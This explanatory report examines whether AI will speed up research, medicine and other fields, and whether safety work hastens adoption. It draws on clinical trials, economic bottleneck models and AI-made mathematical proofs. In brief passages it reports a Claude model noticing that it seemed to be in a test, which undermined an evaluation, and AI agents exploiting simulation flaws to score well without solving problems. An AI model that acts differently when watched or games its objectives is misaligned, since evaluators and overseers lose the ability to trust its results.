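# How AI could speed up science, medicine, clean energy and humanitarian aid, and whether safety work speeds up its adoption

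## What is being claimed, and how could it be tested?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people used to think needed a human mind, such as answering questions, reading medical scans or writing computer code. Most current interest is in large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then write, reason and operate other software. Companies, governments and many scientists expect these systems to speed up research and improve medicine, energy supply and humanitarian aid. A near-term benefit is a gain that arrives within about ten years from systems that exist or nearly exist.

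People often make two claims about these benefits together. The first, the benefit claim, is that AI will soon bring large gains in all four fields. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes the boldest version of this claim, that "powerful AI" might fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He uses the term for AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can carry out long tasks by itself.

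The adoption claim is that early work on making AI safe brings the benefits sooner, because people and institutions take up systems they have reason to trust. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made this case to Canadian members of parliament in February 2026. He said the main barrier to wider use is that people do not trust AI systems, so safety and productivity go together (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the milder claim that uncertainty about safety "is itself holding back adoption". More than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries contributed to it. In November 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation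 and Technology (DSIT) had already called managing AI's risks key to future adoption.

These are informed opinions from people with a stake in the answer. Aguirre wants a ban on superintelligence, the Singapore group wants more money for safety research, and the British government wants a larger industry of AI auditors. That doesn't make them wrong, but the claim that safety work speeds up adoption needs independent evidence. It also needs to be tested separately from the claim that AI brings benefits, since either could be true without the other. AI might cure diseases even if safety research had no effect on anyone's trust in it, and a reassuring certificate might help spread a tool that does no good.

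### From idea to benefit

An idea becomes a benefit in six steps: discovery, development, testing, approval, adoption and an effect on people. Adoption means regular use by the people or institutions a tool is meant for. A product launch does not count, and neither does a pilot project that ends when its grant runs out.

| Link | A new drug | A flood warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A molecule acts on the disease in a dish | A model "predicts" past floods from old rainfall records |
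| Development | Chemists find a form and dose that a factory can make | Engineers connect the model to live river gauges |
| Testing | Doctors try the drug in patients | Forecasters run the model beside their old method for several seasons |
| Approval | A regulator licenses the drug | A weather agency accepts the warnings as grounds for action |
| Adoption | Specialists prescribe it routinely | Aid agencies act on the warnings routinely |
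| Effect on people | Fewer patients fall ill or die | Families get out, or get money, before the water comes |

An invented example shows how time saved at a stage near the top of the table can be lost at a later one. A laboratory normally needs four years to find a drug candidate for a rare lung disease. Development takes two more years, testing six and approval one, and another three pass before most specialists prescribe the drug, which makes sixteen years in all. With AI, the laboratory finds its candidate in one year, which should make the drug available three years sooner. But only one clinic sees enough patients to run the trial, and it has no room for a new one until year six, when testing would have started without AI. Patients still get the drug in year sixteen. The clinic is a bottleneck, a step that limits the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

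The main obstacle differs from field to field. Drug development is slow, as Amodei concedes, but doctors generally use drugs once they exist. Many other technologies work well technically but stall for social reasons.

### Process measures and outcome measures

Researchers can measure at any link. A process measure records how people did the work, such as how fast a nurse gave an antibiotic, how accurate a forecast was, or how many errors a reviewer found in a doctor's notes. An outcome measure records what happened to people, such as illness, death or income.

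Hospital studies offer stronger evidence that AI improves the process of care than that it improves patients' health. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies in which an AI system advised clinicians about adult patients still under their care. Process measures improved consistently. In one trial, patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, got antibiotics after 2.3 hours with an AI alert and 3.0 hours without it. Evidence on survival was thinner. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those did not assign patients at random. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of AI that reads scans at the patient's side. Of these, 13 reported process measures such as time to diagnosis and none measured patients' health, although one had enrolled more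 than 30,000 people. The difference is smaller in general practice, where *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* covers 11 studies, 8 with results for clinicians and 5 with results for patients.

Process measures cost less to collect than outcome measures and give results sooner, and sometimes they are enough. If doctors already know that a treatment saves lives when given early, a study showing that patients get it earlier provides most of the evidence needed. But if nobody has shown that earlier treatment helps, a faster process may not benefit the patient at all.

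### Six kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, on which a model gets a score. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, and they are the only evidence that keeps up with new models, but it is less clear what their scores mean. *Measuring what Matters (2025)*, a review of 445 conference articles on benchmarks, uses the term construct validity for how far a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to represent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)*, researchers mostly report a benchmark result as though it were the ability.

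A randomised trial assigns people or sites to a treatment by chance, so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the treatment. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which 1,298 British adults read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. When the models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, and the control group did better than they did. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information.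 Scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well users would do. A model could score above 80 per cent on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20 per cent.

That is strong evidence, but it has limits. The participants were imagining an illness, and a frightened person with a real headache might describe it better or worse. Trials are also slow and expensive, and each one covers particular people using a particular version of a tool.

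When researchers can't assign cases at random, they look for a natural experiment, an event that affected some cases and not others as if by random assignment. A staggered launch comes close, such as the one Taj and colleagues describe at 19 American hospitals, which switched on a warning system for deteriorating patients at different times. Deaths within 30 days of a warning were about 16 per cent lower than in comparable patients at hospitals that didn't yet have the system. The weakness of this design is that hospitals that start early may differ from those that start late.

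An observational study compares groups that the researchers did not assign, so its results are more likely to mislead. At five hospitals with an AI sepsis alert, researchers compared patients whose clinician confirmed the alert promptly with patients whose clinician did not. A clinician who confirms alerts promptly may be more careful in general, or may be working on a quieter ward, and either could help the patient even if the software did not.

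A projection calculates a future from assumptions. Amodei's forecast assumes that AI could multiply the rate of major biological discoveries by at least ten, which he calls a guess. People can check a projection's assumptions before its date, but not its result.

Historical cases show how similar technologies fared, but they are easy to distort. At the Canadian hearing, Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argued that unregulated AI medicine could cause a backlash and waste the benefits. His example, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, was thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for nausea. He said it crippled over 100,000 babies in North America and led to the creation of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The usual estimate is nearer 10,000 babies worldwide, most of them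 in Europe, and the FDA already existed and had held back approval of the drug. The real history is arguably a better case for testing than Tegmark's version, but it does not show that a safety regime makes people adopt new drugs faster.

The claim that AI brings benefits is easier to test than the claim that safety work speeds up adoption, because researchers can randomise patients or clinics but cannot randomise countries to have more or less AI safety research. They could test part of the adoption claim by showing a safety certificate to some doctors and not to others, but evidence on the larger question has to come mostly from history and natural experiments.

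### New trials of old models

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They also write working software and act as agents, planning and carrying out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Casper and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. Ability is uneven, however. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer automatically and developers can train a model on its successes and failures. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way where answers are harder to check, which is the case in much of medicine and aid work.

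Published trials lag well behind these systems. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 medical papers on generative language models and found only 84 randomised trials among them. The median trial that named its model had tested one released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the choice of model rather than the length of trials, because 62 per cent of the trials used a model family that its developer had stopped updating, and trials of current families were no further behind than other kinds of study. That conclusion is uncertain because only 22 trials used a current family, and a slow trial may begin with a current model and finish with a discontinued one, which makes the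 effects of trial length and model choice hard to separate.

Quicker peer review would remove less than half of the delay between a language model's release and the publication of studies that test it. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 such publications, in medicine and elsewhere. In those from 2026, the median model was 531 days old, and 97 per cent of the publications whose model had a known successor appeared after that successor's release. For journal articles with an available history, the model had typically been out for 299 days when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days.

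*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that about half of the abstracts in its audit drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested, so readers can easily miss that the results may not apply to newer models. Bean's trial, published in February 2026, used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Its findings on what the models knew are out of date, but its finding that people leave out symptoms may last longer because it is about people. A newer model might ask better questions, though, so only a new trial can settle whether that finding still holds.

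### Safety work, assurance and faster adoption

Safety work is research, testing and engineering meant to make AI systems do what people intend, fail rarely and do little harm when they fail. For AI agents, Casper and colleagues' examples include running them in a closed environment to contain mistakes, defending them against instructions that an attacker hides in the material they read, and monitoring them so that a person can step in.

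What counts as safety work matters to the claim that it speeds up adoption. If every gain in reliability counts, the claim is nearly a truism, because people prefer tools that work. The claim becomes interesting, and open to doubt, when applied to work that a buyer would not notice or pay for, such as tests for rare disasters.

Assurance is evidence of a system's safety that an outsider can check, such as an audit, a certificate or a regulator's approval. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the word to accountancy and defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that in June 2026 the government set up a group of experts to help turn assurance into a recognised profession. A company can do excellent safety work without showing it to anyone, and a certificate can be based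 on weak tests. Engineers also distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification was right. A flood warning that is accurate to the hour, as specified, would pass verification but fail validation if it was in a language the villagers couldn't read.

People disagree about how much assurance anyone can give that the most advanced AI systems are safe. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He was speaking of future superintelligent systems, but a related difficulty has already appeared. Casper and colleagues report that a Claude 4.6 model from Anthropic remarked so often on seeming to be in a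 test that the testing organisation Apollo Research judged its own results unreliable as evidence of how the model would otherwise behave.

Finally, "safety speeds adoption" may mean that more people use a tool, that they start using it earlier, or that each user gets more good out of it. Suppose an AI system reads chest X-rays and fifty clinics would buy it as it stands. Safety work might lead thirty more clinics to buy it, or lead the first fifty to buy it two years sooner. Or it might change neither the number nor the date, but show doctors when the system tends to err, so that they act on its good warnings and ignore the bad ones. A count of clinics would miss that last gain, which may be large, since Taj and colleagues concluded that the benefit of hospital alerts depends as much on who receives them and what the recipients do next as on the model's accuracy.

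The meanings can also conflict. If fifty clinics start using a system at once, they give 500 clinic-years of use over ten years. If certification takes two years and eighty clinics then sign up, the total is 640. If only sixty sign up, the total is 480, and certification has reduced the overall benefit unless each clinic also gets more out of the system.

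## How far can AI speed up research when only part of the work is thinking?

The lung drug in the earlier example lost its three-year head start in a queue outside the laboratory. Projects can also lose time inside the laboratory, where much of the work isn't thinking. Scientists grow cells, build instruments, repeat failed experiments and wait. Amodei guesses that biology would move at least ten times faster if AI took over the thinking. In a model built by Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, the speedup ranges from less than one and a half times to more than 200 times, depending mainly on how many research tasks AI can take over.

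### Amodei's forecast

Amodei's October 2024 essay is about powerful AI, a system that did not yet exist. It would run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would have no body, but it could operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to run. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and in a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said it was a few years away. He expected the 5 to 10 years after its arrival to bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

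Amodei borrows his method from economics, where the marginal return to something is what one more unit of it adds while everything else stays the same. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei lists five things that would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. The outside world moves at its own speed, and cells divide at the same rate however clever the scientist is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than accelerators can test. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons. The last limit is the laws of physics, which intelligence can't change.

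Even so, he thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene editor CRISPR, and the same few people tend to make them. Many could have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Many also began as small projects that looked unpromising. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI scientists could pursue many at once. For these reasons, he guesses that AI could speed up progress tenfold, but he doubts that a century's progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

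The history he cites could also have other explanations. A scientist who makes one famous discovery gets money, equipment and talented students, all of which help with the next. A list of successful small projects leaves out the ones that failed. Part of the delay over CRISPR came from a lack of data, since biologists matched its odd stretches of DNA to viruses only in 2005, after other laboratories had sequenced enough viral genomes to compare.

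The assumption Amodei stresses most is that AI will act as a "virtual biologist" that performs, directs and improves nearly everything biologists do, rather than just a tool for analysing their data. Jones's model shows how much the speedup in research depends on AI doing nearly all of the work.

### Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, quotes Amodei's question about the returns to intelligence and turns it into algebra. He treats research as a large set of tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest, and "machines" here means microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Three things then decide what AI can add: the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how far the slow tasks hold back the fast ones. His production function, the equation that turns research work into progress, is

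$$\dot Z = \zeta\, Z^{\varphi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}, \qquad \theta < 0$$

- Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer. Z with a dot over it is the speed at which it improves.
- j is a label for each task, running from 0 to 1, and r(j) is how much of task j gets done. For a human task, that is the hours of work multiplied by the productivity of people. For a machine task, it is the amount of machinery multiplied by that machine's productivity.
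- The integral sign adds up the results over all the tasks.
- θ (theta) is the bottleneck parameter. It sets how much the weakest tasks count.
- φ (phi) sets whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises, and ζ (zeta) is a constant that converts research work into units of Z.

With θ = 1, the part in brackets would be an ordinary average, in which a good result on one task makes up for a poor one on another. As θ falls, poor results count for more. At θ = −1, it is a harmonic average, the number of items divided by the sum of their reciprocals. "Bottlenecks kill infinities," as Jones put it in a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*. If a laboratory does half its tasks at a rate of 1 and the other half at an infinite rate, the ordinary average is infinite, but the harmonic average is 2 ÷ (1 + 0) = 2.

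In the full model, the laboratory also has a fixed budget and can move money between tasks, which makes the gains somewhat larger. American and international statistics suggest that about two thirds of research spending goes on people, so Jones assigns the remaining third to machines. When θ = −1 and the laboratory divides its money as well as it can, each group of tasks accounts for the same share of the delay as of the budget. Making every machine task perfect and free therefore removes a third of the delay, which makes progress 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also moves the money it saves to the human tasks, whose budget grows from two thirds of the total to all of it. This speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5, so the total speedup is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

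The same reasoning gives a general rule. If u is the share of today's spending that goes on tasks AI leaves untouched, then with θ = −1

$$\text{largest possible speed-up} = \left(\frac{1}{u}\right)^2$$

Much of the machine budget pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI perfects only half of the machine tasks, it affects one sixth of spending, so u is 5/6 and progress is 1.44 times as fast. To do better, AI has to take over work that people do now. If it perfects all the machine tasks and takes over 25 per cent of the human ones, the human share of spending falls from two thirds to one half, so u is 1/2 and the ceiling is 4 times. If it takes over 90 per cent of the human tasks instead, u is 1/15 and the ceiling is 15 × 15 = 225 times.

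Jones calls a tenfold speed-up transformative, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by about 10 to 20 times. A speed-up that large requires u to be no more than 1/√10, or about 0.32. Human tasks start at 0.67 of spending, so AI must take over about 53 per cent of them, which Jones rounds to half. At that threshold AI must do the tasks it takes over infinitely well, but the required quality falls quickly as the share rises. In an example where machines already do half of all tasks, AI that took over 80 per cent of the human ones would need to raise machine productivity only about tenfold.

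The speed-up ceilings of 4 and 225 are generous because they assume that telescopes, buildings and chemicals become perfect and free along with the software. If half of the machine budget stays as it is, as in the example that gave 1.44, the ceilings fall to 2.25 and about 18. A tenfold speed-up then requires AI to take over about 78 per cent of the human tasks, which is demanding for a system that cannot do physical work. When Amodei's virtual biologist tells a student which experiment to run, it has automated the choice of experiment, but the student still has to run it.

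### How strong are the bottlenecks?

All of this uses θ = −1, and the choice matters. Jones's formula gives the following ceilings for stronger and weaker bottlenecks:

| Tasks AI does perfectly and for free | Share of spending left untouched | Strong bottlenecks (θ = −2) | Jones's main case (θ = −1) | Weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.3 times | 1.44 times | 1.7 times |
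| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| All machine tasks, 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| Half of machine tasks, 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 9 times | 18 times | 79 times |
| All machine tasks, 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 58 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

The estimate comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which examined how the success of papers and patents in hundreds of fields related to the people who worked on them. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. This is good evidence that a strong colleague doesn't fully make up for a weak one, but weaker evidence about machines. A person on a team is not the same thing as a task, and human researchers differ from one another far less than a person differs from a computer. Using the estimate to predict the effect of infinitely productive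 AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

Jones has other reasons for a low θ. One is that research already uses machines that are almost infinitely better than people at some tasks. Statistical software can run in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Economists use it constantly but don't seem to understand the economy ten times as quickly as before, though he admits this is hard to measure. Another reason is that many projects fail if a single part fails. A score of 98 per cent is very good in an exam, but a rocket with 2 per cent of its parts missing won't fly. For the same reason, a benchmark that takes an ordinary average of marks may be a poor guide to whether AI can finish a research project.

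Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, has reached a similar view of the whole economy, and calls a bottleneck a "weak link". *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a model in which every task is essential. If all tasks but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. According to Balsinde's summary of a talk on the model (2026), infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise national income by only about 2 per cent.

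Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given them any new tasks, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This agrees with Benjamin Jones's result that the share of tasks automated matters more than exceptional performance on a few. The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and in which year, a step they call heroic.

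Their simulations show that the large gains can come late. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

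### The slow steps in a biology laboratory

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the biologist Niko McCarty agreed with much of Amodei's essay but thought that most of the limits in biology are physical. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology begins with cloning, in which a scientist copies a piece of DNA, pastes it into a loop and puts the loop into living cells. This takes up to a week. The usual laboratory bacteria divide every 20 minutes at best, and human cells about once a day. Ordering the DNA for one human protein costs several hundred dollars. Scientists can't skip these steps by calculating the answer, because they often can't predict even whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium.

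Jones's model may understate this kind of obstacle, because it measures progress for a given budget, and waiting costs little. An incubator full of cells accounts for a tiny share of the spending but can determine how long the whole project takes. More money can buy incubators to run more experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on the result of the last one still has to wait for it.

Suppose a laboratory needs eight rounds of experiments to solve a problem, and each round takes ten days: two for planning and analysis, seven for cloning and one for the test itself. If AI makes the planning and analysis instant, a round takes eight days and the project takes 64 days instead of 80, which is 1.25 times as fast. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to need only four rounds, the project takes 32 days, which is 2.5 times as fast as the original. Amodei mentions better choice of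 experiments only in a footnote, but it is one of the more convincing ways for intelligence to save time on physical work, because it doesn't require cells to grow faster.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that as the cost of a new hypothesis approaches zero, more ideas will wait for laboratory tests. They work at Google DeepMind, which builds AI for science and has no obvious reason to understate what it can do. A plant breeder with a promising drought-resistant crop still has to wait for a growing season, and treatments for chronic illness need years of observation in patients. The researchers predict "jagged" progress, fastest in fields where a computer can check the answer.

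Benjamin Jones wrote in 2025 that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but might do much less in drug development or particle physics. Tomašev and colleagues cite an example from mathematics in 2026, when a large group of AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Breakthroughs like this are consistent with Jones's model.

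### Can intelligence remove a bottleneck?

The most serious objection to these models is that they start from a fixed list of tasks, which a clever enough scientist might change. Amodei expects AI to be held back by the other limits at first, then increasingly to find ways around them, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces a test on live animals. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve all tasks in the same generic way. Real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them up. Coey also suggests counting AI systems as a new kind of worker, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population, but concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

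The history of reading and writing DNA gives some support to both sides. According to McCarty, reading a human genome cost 100 million dollars in 2001 and 700 dollars in 2021. Ingenuity nearly removed that bottleneck without powerful AI, but it took twenty years. Biologists could then read far more DNA than they could understand, so understanding it became the new bottleneck. The cost of writing DNA has fallen less. The price of a single letter dropped from about 20 dollars in 2000 to 10 cents, and has not fallen since 2020.

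Robots are the most direct way for AI to do physical laboratory work. Tomašev and colleagues describe automated laboratories that let a program order an experiment much as it would call a piece of software, and these already work for some kinds of chemistry and biology. Dealing with unexpected problems is harder to automate. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket into the cell cultures. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

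Simulation could remove the physical step altogether. McCarty hopes for a "virtual cell" that biologists could experiment on by computer, but building one requires far better measurements of real cells, so the laboratory work has to come first. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score well without solving the real problem. They recommend using simulations to discard weak ideas before a real test, not to replace it.

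Some critics think Amodei is too cautious. They say he assumes that AI will stay only somewhat cleverer than the best scientists for the whole decade, although it could presumably help to design its successors. They also argue that humanity has never applied that much thought to speeding up experiments, so nobody can be confident about which limits would hold. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor similarly argues that Charles Jones is too cautious, and expects economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because Bayesian Investor believes automation will come sooner. Amodei does expect AI to improve itself, but he thinks the other limits will soon absorb most of the gain. He also suspects that his own forecast is close to the fastest change society could tolerate.

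This dispute is mostly about what share of tasks AI will take over and how soon, which researchers could measure. Benjamin Jones recommends breaking research projects into small steps and testing AI on each one. PaperBench, a benchmark from 2025, did this for 20 machine learning papers, split into 8,316 separately marked tasks, and the best AI system of the time scored 21 per cent. Newer systems are much more capable, but machine learning research happens almost entirely on computers, while a similar list for a biology laboratory would have to include physical tasks such as pipetting.

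Progress may also get harder as it goes on, which is why the equation contains φ. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes two conflicting studies. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that it takes 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Teresa Fort and colleagues studied four decades of company records and found that firms get at least as many ideas for their research money as they used to. They trace the slowdown in growth to something that affects all firms alike, whether or not they have new ideas. If they are right, more ideas from AI might not do much for the economy by themselves.

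The growing difficulty of research matters less to Amodei's forecast than one might expect, because human scientists would face the same hard problems over a century that AI would face in a decade. In Jones's equation, how far a field advances depends on the total research effort, whatever the value of φ. But human effort would probably grow in the meantime. If it grew by 3 per cent a year, the next 50 years would produce about 113 years' worth of research at today's level. A tenfold speed-up would then need about 11 years to match that, instead of the 5 it would need if human effort stayed constant.

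Broad goals are even harder to reach. Benjamin Jones points out that a person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease, so living much longer requires progress against many illnesses, and the slowest field limits the overall gain. Amodei also forecasts a doubling of the human lifespan, which is therefore much less likely than a rapid advance against one disease.

Gains far below tenfold would still be valuable. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times. The new growth rate would be 1.44 times the old one, the same increase as in his example where AI perfects half of the machine tasks and takes over no human ones. A decade at the new rate would bring as much progress as about 14 years at the old one.

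## What happened in fields where AI solved a central problem?

Jones's model predicts much larger gains from AI in research that is nearly all thinking than in research that also needs experiments. AI has now solved central problems in both kinds of field, so this prediction can be partly checked against experience. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled four famous questions in mathematics, theoretical computer science and mathematical physics. In structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules in living things, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2's predictions of protein shapes in 2021. Two economists have since measured what other scientists did with them.

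### Four proofs in one autumn

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which can take years if the proof is long. All four AI proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the axioms or earlier steps. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. A theorem is therefore finished once its proof passes, whereas a promising drug molecule still faces years of trials.

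The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Engineers and forecasters use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν (nu) is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. In two of them, the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts, and in the other two, it can break down under a smooth force.

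On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof of both breakdown statements. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. Its energy stays finite because it shrinks as it speeds up. The hard part was keeping the outside force smooth, since an infinite force can easily make the equations break down. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

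OpenAI's staff steered the search but did none of the mathematics. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When about 100 agents solved a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they collected the best ideas from each group and passed them to the other groups.

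The figure of 88 hours leaves out the agents' work on other problems and earlier work by mathematicians. OpenAI had set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, and less than half of the text they generated concerned Navier–Stokes, so 88 hours is how long a successful attempt took, not a typical one. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already found a promising way to break fluid equations with an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, then spent about a year developing it with language models, and by 15 August they had broken the Euler equations. On 20 November, again with heavy use of AI, they released a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can break down without any outside force. Its human-readable version was still incomplete when Tao (2026) reported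 the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver is given a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, and must find out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With n variables there are $2^n$ choices, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. Computer scientists knew faster methods, but the hypothesis held that the worst-case time of any method still grows exponentially, at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. The next day Anthropic (2026) published one discovered by an internal Claude model, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The $o(n)$ in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed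 fraction of n.

This overturns an assumption behind many claims that other problems are hard, but it does not speed up computing in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a puzzle.

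OpenAI's other October result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between subatomic particles. They have relied on it for decades without a proof that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's system produced that proof for the pure theory, which contains the force-carrying particles but no matter. This solves half of another Millennium Prize problem, but the other half, proving that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, remains open.

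The last of the four, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers s. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a smooth estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error in that estimate grows only slightly faster than the square root of x.

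In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis but had raised the minimum share of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof made with Claude, which also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of the work as months of repeated attempts under expert guidance, unlike most of OpenAI's October results, which came from a single prompt.

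### What a checked proof leaves for people to do

Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but people have to check that the formal theorem matches the announced result. For Yang–Mills, this took a committee of five physicists and mathematicians about a month. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, a problem that proof checkers do not detect.

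The same job took a day for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already written and vetted a formal statement of it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Checking the 17 million lines of code was quicker than agreeing on how to state a much-used physical theory. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

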